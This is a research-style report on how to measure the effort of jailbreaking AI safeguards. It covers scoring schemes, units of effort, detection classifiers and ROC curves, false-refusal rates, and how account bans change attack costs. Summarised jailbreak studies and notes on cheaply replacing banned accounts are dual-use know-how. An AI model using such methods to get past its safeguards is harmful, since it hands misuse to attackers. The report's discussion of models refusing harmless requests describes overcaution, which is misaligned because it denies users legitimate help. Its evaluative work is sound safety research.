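Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, counts more kinds of effort. In its manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), each attack's "attack potential" score is the sum of points for five factors.

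| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to one day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets known to a few insiders |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for a month or more, or at least 100 samples |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom equipment |

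An attack with a score of 9 or less requires only a "Basic" attacker. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). Evaluators list the possible attacks, score them and test them where necessary. A single successful attack can fail the product. For example, a product that its developer says resists High attackers fails if an attack that scores 21 works.

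The manual's example is a login code of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. These rules leave 5,026 four-digit codes. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the code takes about 42 hours on average. A layman with standard equipment could do it, and the attack scores only 1 point.

The point values are a convention, and the manual describes them as "not mathematically proven". Adding them also assumes that one kind of effort can replace another at a fixed rate. For example, needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, almost as many as two months of work. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the equivalent international standard in May, but certificates numbered 2026 in *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish testing company Combitech, still refer to the 2022 manual.

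The Common Criteria scale is too coarse for many results on AI safeguards. Of AISI's two universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, one took ten minutes of expert time and the other took more than seven hours. Both times are under a day, so both score 0 for time. If each attack needed one expert, public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, each would score 6 points and count as Basic, despite the fortyfold difference in working time.

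Standards bodies have recognised part of this problem. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal for a new international standard, explains that evaluators cannot apply the generic table to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It suggests redefining the five factors in terms that deep learning researchers use, such as the number of queries and the graphics processor time an attack needs. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project as a working draft in *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. However, the proposed table is mainly for image recognition, such as identifying faces or road signs, and not for language model safeguards.

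### What carries over to AI models

Cryptography is the poorest fit because its curves are upper bounds on what attackers can achieve, while the curves measured on AI models are lower bounds. A cryptographer's ε is the most that any attacker could achieve in the time allowed. Testing an AI model shows what at least one attacker can achieve, and someone with a better method may do far better for the same money. No proof rules this out for current models, and an attacker doesn't have to solve a well-studied mathematical problem first.

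Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues (2025) of 12 defences for language models. The defences' developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. Stating the original results in "bits of security" would have made them look like guarantees.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning applies mainly to finding a new jailbreak, because that is a search for a mistake, and a few expert attempts are weak evidence of how long the next search will take. Using a known jailbreak is more predictable, since testers can run it many times on each request and estimate its success rate with the methods for repeated attempts. A test result that combines the effort of finding a jailbreak with the effort of using it is hard to apply to an attacker who only has to do one of them.

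An attacker can also copy a jailbreak from someone else, whereas a burglar who buys the right drill still has to spend the time drilling. If finding a jailbreak costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and people use it *n* times in total, then the average cost per use is

*F*/*n* + *c*

Seven hours of expert work spread over 1,000 uses comes to about 25 seconds per use. Common Criteria partly accounts for such reuse. Its evaluators assume that finding a weakness produces a step-by-step script that works on other copies of the product, and according to its manual, freely distributed tools can replace expertise.

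Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on an open model and tried them on another, Qwen3-8B, where the attacks succeeded on 15% of harmful requests within ten steps. Each success took much less compute than a direct attack of the same type on a smaller Qwen3 model. This is only one pairing of small models, but it suggests that reusing an attack on another model can save effort, although some requests remain hard to attack successfully.

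A provider that notices a jailbreak can patch it by retraining the model or changing its filters, which limits *n* and forces attackers to search again. The effort a jailbreak takes is therefore measured for one version of a system on one date, and how much that figure matters in practice depends on how quickly the provider would detect and fix the jailbreak. However, a patch cannot take back answers the model has already given. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed using reliable records of a breach in place of stronger protection, and gave the example of a military plan that its owners can replace once they know it has leaked. Instructions for making a weapon differ from such a plan because they remain just as useful to the person who got them after the breach is discovered.

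A developer that releases a model for download cannot patch the copies people already have, limit their attempts or suspend their accounts. Attacking such a model is like guessing passwords offline, where no server limits the number of guesses, so the high-effort end of the curve matters much more than it does for a hosted model. A provider that hosts its model and reliably blocks users after ten suspicious requests might care most about the low-effort end, unless attackers can open many accounts.

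Password guessing is the best fit of the four. Password researchers measure success over a large number of targets, some much easier than others, and they report different points on the curve for attackers with different budgets. AI testers can do the same with a list of harmful requests. They cannot copy Bonneau's calculation of the best attack, because nobody has a table showing how likely every possible prompt is to work. Like the earlier researchers who ran cracking programs, they could see a better attack move their curves as much as a better word list moved Schneier's.

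Searching for a universal jailbreak is more like testing a safe, because one success defeats the safeguards across most of a domain and there is no large set of targets to average over. A tester can report how many hours people with a stated level of expertise spent attacking a particular version, what tools and access they had, and whether they succeeded. If they did not, the tester should present the result like a safe rating, as a length of time the safeguards withstood attack and not as an estimate of when they would fail.

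## What should be counted as effort?

A safe's rating measures effort in minutes of work with tools, and a password curve measures it in guesses. Testers of AI models have at least seven units to choose from, and an attack that takes little effort in one unit can take a lot in another. For example, someone who tries thousands of prompts on an open model and sends only the best one to a company's hosted model has used a lot of computing but made only one call to the target.

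| Unit | Who can observe it | How fast a result goes out of date | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The tester | Slowly, if the attack stays the same | How much work each attempt takes |
| Calls to the target model | The tester and the provider | Slowly, if the attack stays the same | Computing done elsewhere, human time |
| Tokens | Whoever pays for them | With each generation of models | The size of the model that produced them |
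| Floating-point operations | Anyone who has the model's weights | Within a year or two | Human time, the risk of detection |
| Dollars | The tester | Within months | The risk of detection, differences between attackers' costs |
| Expert hours | The tester, if the experts keep records | When someone publishes the technique | Differences between experts |
| Attacker skill | Nobody directly | When a stronger attacker model comes out | How long the attacker persists |

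Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the additions and multiplications a computer performs to run a model. A result in any of these units can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

Attempts are the easiest to count, but one attempt can involve far more work than another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* allowed 250 steps per request for GCG, an attack that uses signals from inside the model to search for text to add to the request, and 20 steps for PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The paper's discounted score compares the steps an attack took with the maximum allowed, so 20 steps of PAIR carry the same penalty as 250 steps of GCG. PAIR also ran for all 20 steps every time, so its discounted scores are always exactly four fifths of its ordinary ASR (48%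 instead of 60% on one model) and don't show how early the successes came.

Counting attempts works well for one attack on one model, as in the formulas for repeated sampling. To compare different attacks, testers need a unit that means the same thing for each.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because they can add up all the computing in an attack, whichever model performs it. Running a language model takes roughly

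2 × *N* × *L* operations

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *L* is the number of tokens. Working backwards through the model to get the signals that GCG needs takes about twice as many. For each step of an attack, they add the operations used by the target, by any attacker model and by the judge. The total doesn't depend on the type of chip or on how efficiently someone runs it, both of which can change the running time enormously.

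The risk-compute curve is an effort curve that measures effort as an average. For each limit on the number of steps, it plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within that limit against the average number of operations spent per request. An attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests pull the average down. A point at 50 trillion operations therefore doesn't mean that every request received 50 trillion.

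They summarise each curve with two numbers. The first is the average compute spent per request by the time the attack has broken 50% of requests. The second is average efficiency, which is based on the area under the curve and which they report as the risk gained per trillion operations. However, the formula they print gives the curve's average height, which has no unit. Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. On one model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, but PAIR's efficiency was seven times GCG's.

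The study covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It used GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from a small set of ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. They used two lists of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). These are some of the HarmBench results for the computing needed to reach 50%, in trillions of operations:

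| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu3-8B after its first stage of alignment training | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B after all stages | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the effort required rises 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the templates. The ratios on JailbreakBench were almost the same, 19.8 and 2.7, although some of its requests come from HarmBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against high-effort attacks but little against low-effort ones.

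That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so every pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation, even if it is no better at refusing. This accounts for most of the 20-fold rise. The template figure hides much of the rise in the computation needed to query the target, because it includes the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the size of the target. JailBroken's total covers only the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and a typical reply from the smallest model takes about a quarter of a trillion operations, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 trillion. An attacker who simply read the replies wouldn't need that computation. The success rates after ten steps are easier to interpret. GCG's fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the templates' fell only from 99%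 to 94%. The larger model does seem to resist GCG better, but by much less than a comparison of 20 with 2.8 suggests.

Comparisons between models of the same size avoid this problem. Tulu3 was hardest to break after its first stage of alignment training, in which it learned to imitate example answers. Two further stages made it easier to break. Within ten steps, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests to the first-stage model and 90% of requests to the final model. The effort needed to reach 50% halved between those two stages.

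Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Under PAIR, the two models' curves cross, as the curves of the invented Models A and B do. The original fails less often at low computing budgets, but SafeRL fails less often at higher ones. After ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of requests to SafeRL. Under GCG, SafeRL failed more often at every budget, and after ten steps the attack had succeeded on 67% of requests to SafeRL and 36% of requests to the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned to resist attacks written in natural language, which GCG's strings of odd tokens don't resemble.

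The effort needed also depends on the kind of harm. When the researchers used templates on SafeRL, reaching 50% took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, which has different categories, the spread was about threefold. A single curve for all requests would overstate how well this model resists requests for help with cybercrime.

All of these models are small by current standards, ten steps is a short attack, and nobody adapted the attacks to a particular defence. The figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as estimates of the effort needed to attack a leading model.

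### Counting calls to the target

He and colleagues argue against using a single computing total, because an attacker can't freely exchange one kind of computing for another. The provider can't see operations on the attacker's own machine, but every call to the target uses up a quota and may trigger a warning or a ban. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can therefore carry very different risks for the attacker. FLOPs are also hard to measure on closed models, because outsiders don't know how many operations a reply takes. Calls are easy to count on any model, and every attack that lacks access to a model's internals has to make them.

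Under their rules, refusals and blocked replies count as effort, as do calls an attack makes while warming up. Ten replies requested in one batch count as ten calls. Calls to the attacker model and the judge go in separate columns.

On this axis, Best-of-N overtook TAP somewhere between five and 100 calls. Unlike Best-of-N, TAP needs an attacker model to write its prompts. If the axis included the attacker model's computation, TAP's curve would stretch to the right and Best-of-N would overtake it sooner. At some budgets, someone who rents computers by the hour might then prefer Best-of-N, while someone worried about a ban would prefer TAP.

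He and colleagues also plot two resources at once. For success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, they find the fewest target calls each attack needs to reach that rate, and plot that number against the average number of calls to the attacker model. They then mark an attack if every rival that needs fewer calls of one kind needs more of the other. Within 100 target calls on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six of the attacks that use an attacker model reached 60% and three reached 90%.

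No attack needed the fewest calls to both the target model and the attacker model at every success rate. ReNeLLM generally needed the fewest target calls, but it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it, which takes many attacker calls. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming generally needed more target calls but fewer attacker calls. Combining the two counts into a single total requires deciding how many attacker calls equal one target call, and the answer depends on who is attacking.

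Counting target calls still misses much of the effort. He and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out tokens, prices and the time people spend writing templates, and that they have not extended it to multi-turn conversations. The missing human time is important. One hand-written template succeeded on 62% of requests with the first call, which looks almost effortless only because the axis leaves out the work of devising the template.

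The link between calls and detection also needs evidence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* similarly argues that each extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, but leaves open how well real detection systems use those chances. A hundred calls from one account in an hour are probably easier to spot than a hundred calls from fifty accounts over a month, even though the number of calls is the same.

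### Counting tokens

Tokens are a compromise between calls and FLOPs. Testers can count them without knowing a closed model's size, and the count reflects the length of each call. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up all the tokens that the attacker, target and judge models read and write. Some models also produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and testers have to rely on the provider's usage figures to count those.

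*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots the success rates of many attacks against the average number of tokens they use per query. PAIR and one other attack had high success rates, but three others achieved competitive rates with far fewer tokens. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone would have hidden that difference.

By the formula above, a token from a model with 70 billion parameters takes ten times as much computing as one from a model with 7 billion. A total token count is therefore easiest to interpret when every attack uses the same models. Otherwise, testers should list the tokens for each model separately.

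### Counting dollars

Money is the unit that most readers understand, and it allows a direct comparison with what attackers can afford. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests AI models on hacking challenges, proposes the expected cost per success:

total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

In one challenge, a model had to exploit a mistake in how a system used cryptography. It succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost an average of $3.81, so a success cost about $224. A harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, had a higher success rate (4.16%), but a run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many criminals could afford these sums.

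The expected cost is an average, and what an attacker actually spends depends on luck. If every run has the same 1.7% chance of success, half of attackers would succeed after spending about $155, while an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of success would need about $670. The estimate may also rest on very few successes. One success in 60 runs gives a rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 9%. At $3.81 a run, the expected cost would then be between about $43 and $9,000.

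The expected cost also depends on when the tester abandons a run. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because they ended when the model reached its goal, while failed runs continued to the limit. If every success had come by $7.15 and the attacker had always stopped there, the expected cost would have been about $172 instead of $965. Real successes vary in cost, but testers could try several limits and report the one with the lowest expected cost.

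This measure suits attackers who can try again without consequences and don't much care which of many systems they break into. It fails for a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to enter one particular system unnoticed. Irregular points out that a failed attempt in this case may alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political crisis. If the group gets only five attempts at a 1.7% chance each, it has about an 8% chance of success, however much money it has left.

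When a model never succeeds, the expected cost cannot be calculated, so Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before stopping. A challenge still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign that the task is probably beyond the model's ability, which is reasonable only after many runs, because a model with a 3% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

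Averaging over different requests causes another problem. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same calculation for jailbreaks, dividing the average effort spent on each request by the success rate. Suppose one request breaks on the first call and another is still unbroken when the tester stops after 100. The effort per success is 101 calls, but it would have been 1,001 if the tester had stopped after 1,000 instead. Neither figure tells the reader how many calls it takes to break either request. An effort curve would show one early success and one censored result.

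*TRACE* also divides the effort per success on a defended model by the effort per success on the same model without the defence. If an attack takes 5 calls per success without the defence and 100 with it, the ratio is 20. The ratio has no unit, and it may stay accurate for longer than a price if the costs of attacking both models fall together. But only someone with access to the undefended model can calculate it.

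Prices go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year two years later. If hacking followed the 13-fold trend, the $224 success would cost about $17 after one year.

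*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms, which let models do the same task with fewer operations. FLOP counts therefore go out of date too, though more slowly than prices. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. An attack that uses the best available model can therefore become more expensive even as last year's attack becomes cheaper to repeat.

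Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that anyone can convert FLOPs into dollars with a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, but that factor changes over time. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the price of tokens fell in 2026 while the price of renting AI chips rose. The dollar cost of the same operations would therefore have fallen or risen depending on whether an attacker bought tokens or rented chips. Irregular suggests publishing token counts next to dollar figures so that readers can update the price themselves.

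A dollar figure also depends on assumptions about how the attacker tests candidate attacks. In pricing a universal jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) assumes that the attacker runs a cheap first test on each candidate and pays for a full test only if the candidate passes.

### Attacker skill and expert time

Two people with the same budget can get very different results. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by using language models as attackers, because a model's ability is easier to vary than a person's. They retrained 22 open models not to refuse to take part and set them against 29 target models in more than 600 pairs. The attackers used four methods, with up to 25 attempts per request.

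To measure ability on both sides, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Better-scoring models were better attackers on average, and most better-scoring targets were harder to break. For a single target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the gap between the two scores. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, both as fractions of 1, the gap is

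ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*))

and the typical relationship across targets was

ln(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker that scores the same as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 89.8%. The formula then gives a success rate of about 73% against a target that scores 76%, and about 7% against one that scores 96%. They forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

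There are good reasons to doubt that forecast. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how their developers trained them, so general ability is an unreliable measure of how well a model resists attack. It is also a rough measure of how well a model attacks, since attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in subjects such as psychology than in the natural sciences. This may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. A person who finds a trick that works on one request can reuse it on the next, which the four methods did not allow for. AISI's experts, who spend hours on a system rather than making 25 attempts, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by December 2025.

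The finding that stronger models make better attackers implies that systems already in service may become easier to break, even if they haven't changed, when someone releases a stronger open model. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems after each such release.

Skill is awkward as a horizontal axis because an attacker can't increase it at will, and no one knows how many extra attempts would make up for a given lack of skill. It works better as a label for each curve. Testers can draw one curve for novices and another for experts, then compare them at the same number of hours or dollars.

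Expert hours combine skill and time, and they include the work of inventing a new attack, which counts of calls and FLOPs mostly leave out. AISI's ten minutes and seven hours are measured this way. But one expert may achieve as much in an hour as another does in a week, and hours of unaided work are hard to compare with hours spent supervising an AI system that searches for jailbreaks. Common Criteria adds up points for expertise, time and equipment, but testers of AI models can report them separately by stating who did the work, how long it took and what tools they had.

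### Matching the unit to the question

Calls to the target are the best unit for a company that hosts its model and wants to know whether its monitoring will stop an attack in time. Preferably, the company should also report the number of accounts used and the period over which the calls were made. For a company about to release a model's weights, better units are FLOPs, or dollars at release-date prices with an allowance for how fast prices fall.

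Dollars are the natural unit for asking whether criminals could afford to automate an attack on many systems. For an attack on one well-defended system, the chance of success within a few attempts is more informative. To measure how hard it is to find a new universal jailbreak, testers should record expert hours and describe the experts.

Researchers who compare attack methods need to count the attacker's computing as well as the calls to the target. Plotting the two on separate axes avoids having to convert one into the other. A count of attempts is often enough to compare two versions of a model of the same size under the same attack.

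Testers can choose the unit of effort after the tests if they log every call, the tokens each model used, the prices on the day and the hours people worked. Anyone with the log can then draw the curve in several units, which isn't possible from a dollar total alone.

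## What do detection curves teach about reporting trade-offs?

An attacker who calls a hosted model risks detection by the provider. Many providers run a classifier, a program that scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful. The provider chooses a cut-off, and every exchange that scores above it raises an alarm. An alarm can block the answer, trigger a closer check or count towards a ban.

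A lower cut-off catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. Engineers have drawn this trade-off as a curve since radar research in the 1940s, and the same trade-off affects how to read an effort curve.

### The ROC curve

Two rates describe a classifier at a given cut-off. The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. An invented classifier might have these rates:

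| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 20% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off, from one that flags nothing to one that flags everything. To run the classifier, the provider has to pick one point on the curve, called the operating point.

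The best operating point depends partly on how many alarms people can handle. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes how two groups used the same detector for malicious software packages. For the maintainers of PyPI, a huge public collection of Python packages, the researchers set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, which produced about two false alarms a day. They set it at 10% for a company, which had only 1.24 false alarms a day because it checks far fewer packages.

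Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. But the area gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and a provider can't use most of them. If a provider can only use rates up to 0.1%, a classifier that catches nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones is useless to it, but still has an area of 0.999 because the usable rates take up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis.

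### How privacy researchers changed what they report

Researchers who study membership inference faced this problem with attacks in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in a model's training data. Most early papers reported the attack's accuracy or the area under its ROC curve.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued against both measures by comparing two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. They have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

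Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with a real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes only a small error on it. The attack was right 60% of the time when half the records came from the training data, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it identified none of the training records. They recommended plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low rates. For quick comparisons, they recommended quoting the detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate.

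Other researchers adopted the idea. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a "growing consensus" that average accuracy was not a meaningful measure of these attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats detection at low false-alarm rates as the conventional measure and reports the area under the full curve only as a supplement.

Misuse classifiers with similar summary scores can differ widely in how many harmful requests they catch at a given false-alarm rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On requests, the Iris classifier scored 88.8% and a DeepSeek model scored 88.5%. When the researchers set each to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

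### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a provider runs the invented classifier at 95% detection and 1% false alarms. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*πD* ÷ (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

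where *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false in systems that look for hackers in computer logs. Its example is a small site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the system detected every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before that point, but based this on evidence from power stations and factories because nobody had tested it in computer security.

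The share of real alarms therefore means little unless the reader knows how common misuse is. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text filter, gives this share for assumed harmful-message rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At a rate of 1%, about half of the invented classifier's alarms would be real. That figure would badly mislead a provider that sees one harmful request in 100,000.

Providers can reduce the problem by checking flagged exchanges again. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones. About one in 12 of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

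Anthropic built a system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The first classifier uses very little compute to check the model's internal activity, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The whole system refuses only 0.05% of requests.

When a defence has several stages, testers have to state what counts as an alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives an extreme example. Depending on how the researchers reduced the defence's three possible outcomes to two, the same run had either a 94.77% detection rate and an 11.70% false-alarm rate, or a 0.80% detection rate and a 1.51% false-alarm rate. Neither pair of figures shows that the defence sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer.

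### False refusals as a second axis

The provider chooses the operating point on a ROC curve, but on an effort curve the attacker chooses it by deciding how much effort to make. The provider still affects the effort curve by setting the cut-off for refusing requests. A lower cut-off generally makes attacks less successful at every level of effort, but it also makes the system refuse more harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a perfect effort curve, with an attack success rate of zero throughout. Readers therefore need the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, to interpret an effort curve.

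Anthropic's first tests of its classifiers show how much the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing ordinary traffic matters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how 405 people were invited to attack a prototype, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

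The researchers then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, and refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so quoting them next to the 0.38-point increase would combine the prototype's robustness with the practical version's refusal rate.

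Cunningham and colleagues report both measures for each of four later systems. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
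| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest jailbreak rate, but there is only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the two-stage system. If both had the same underlying rate of nine per million, testers would find at most one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts almost half the time. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two-stage system. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only about an eighth as much computing.

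Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 0.05% is a share of individual queries, while the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, each of which can contain many queries. The rates differ more than sevenfold, but in Cunningham and colleagues' own table, refusals fell by only about a third from the oldest design to the newest.

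A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, described asking Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model, which testers would miss if they counted only outright refusals.

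The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers, each set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The paper's own classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The harmless sessions were deliberately difficult, so the 5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on everyday traffic.

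SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* uses questions written by biologists to test whether models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous questions refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, and even the worst answered 75%. The most cautious models refused more harmless questions, mostly ones close to a dangerous topic. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous questions without answering fewer of the harmless ones, so extra safety doesn't always require more false refusals.

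The BioTIER results don't include jailbreaks, so they cover only the low-effort end of an effort curve. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report false alarms on harmless prompts as well as how easily attackers can get past the safeguards.

### How bans bend an effort curve

Without detection, an attacker who can keep trying a request will eventually succeed if every attempt has some chance of working. Bans change this. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. Let *P* be the chance that an account ever succeeds. Either the first attempt works, or it fails without a ban and the attacker is back at the start:

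*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*P*

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *p* ÷ (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

If *p* is 1% and *d* is 5%, the account has only a 17% chance of ever succeeding.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success without bans | Chance of success with bans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 17% |

Bans barely affect the start of the curve but flatten the rest. They give the most protection on requests where each attempt is already unlikely to succeed. If an account has a 5% risk of a ban after each failed attempt, its chance of ever succeeding is 69% when each attempt has a 10% chance, but only 2% when each has a 0.1% chance.

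An attacker who can open new accounts can keep going. On average, success takes 1/*P* accounts, or about six in this example. The average number of attempts is still 1/*p* = 100, because a ban doesn't change the chance that the next attempt works. If each attempt costs *c* and each account costs *A*, the expected cost of a success is

*c*/*p* + *A*/*P*

At five cents an attempt, a success costs about $11 if accounts cost $1 each, and $600 if they cost $100 each. Plotted against money, the effort curve again climbs towards 100%, at a rate that depends on the price of an account.

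According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave considers bans weak for now because resellers make it cheap to replace an account. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise *A* without forcing users to prove their identity. FAR.AI's own *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates costs from the price and number of attempts and doesn't account for accounts lost to bans.

Testers can measure this effect without banning their own red team. Clymer and colleagues propose telling team members when they would have lost an account and adding a time penalty to their record. They worry that constant bans would leave the team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

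The formula assumes that *p* and *d* stay the same, but an attacker may learn which wording avoids suspicion, and a provider may link new accounts to banned ones and watch them more closely.

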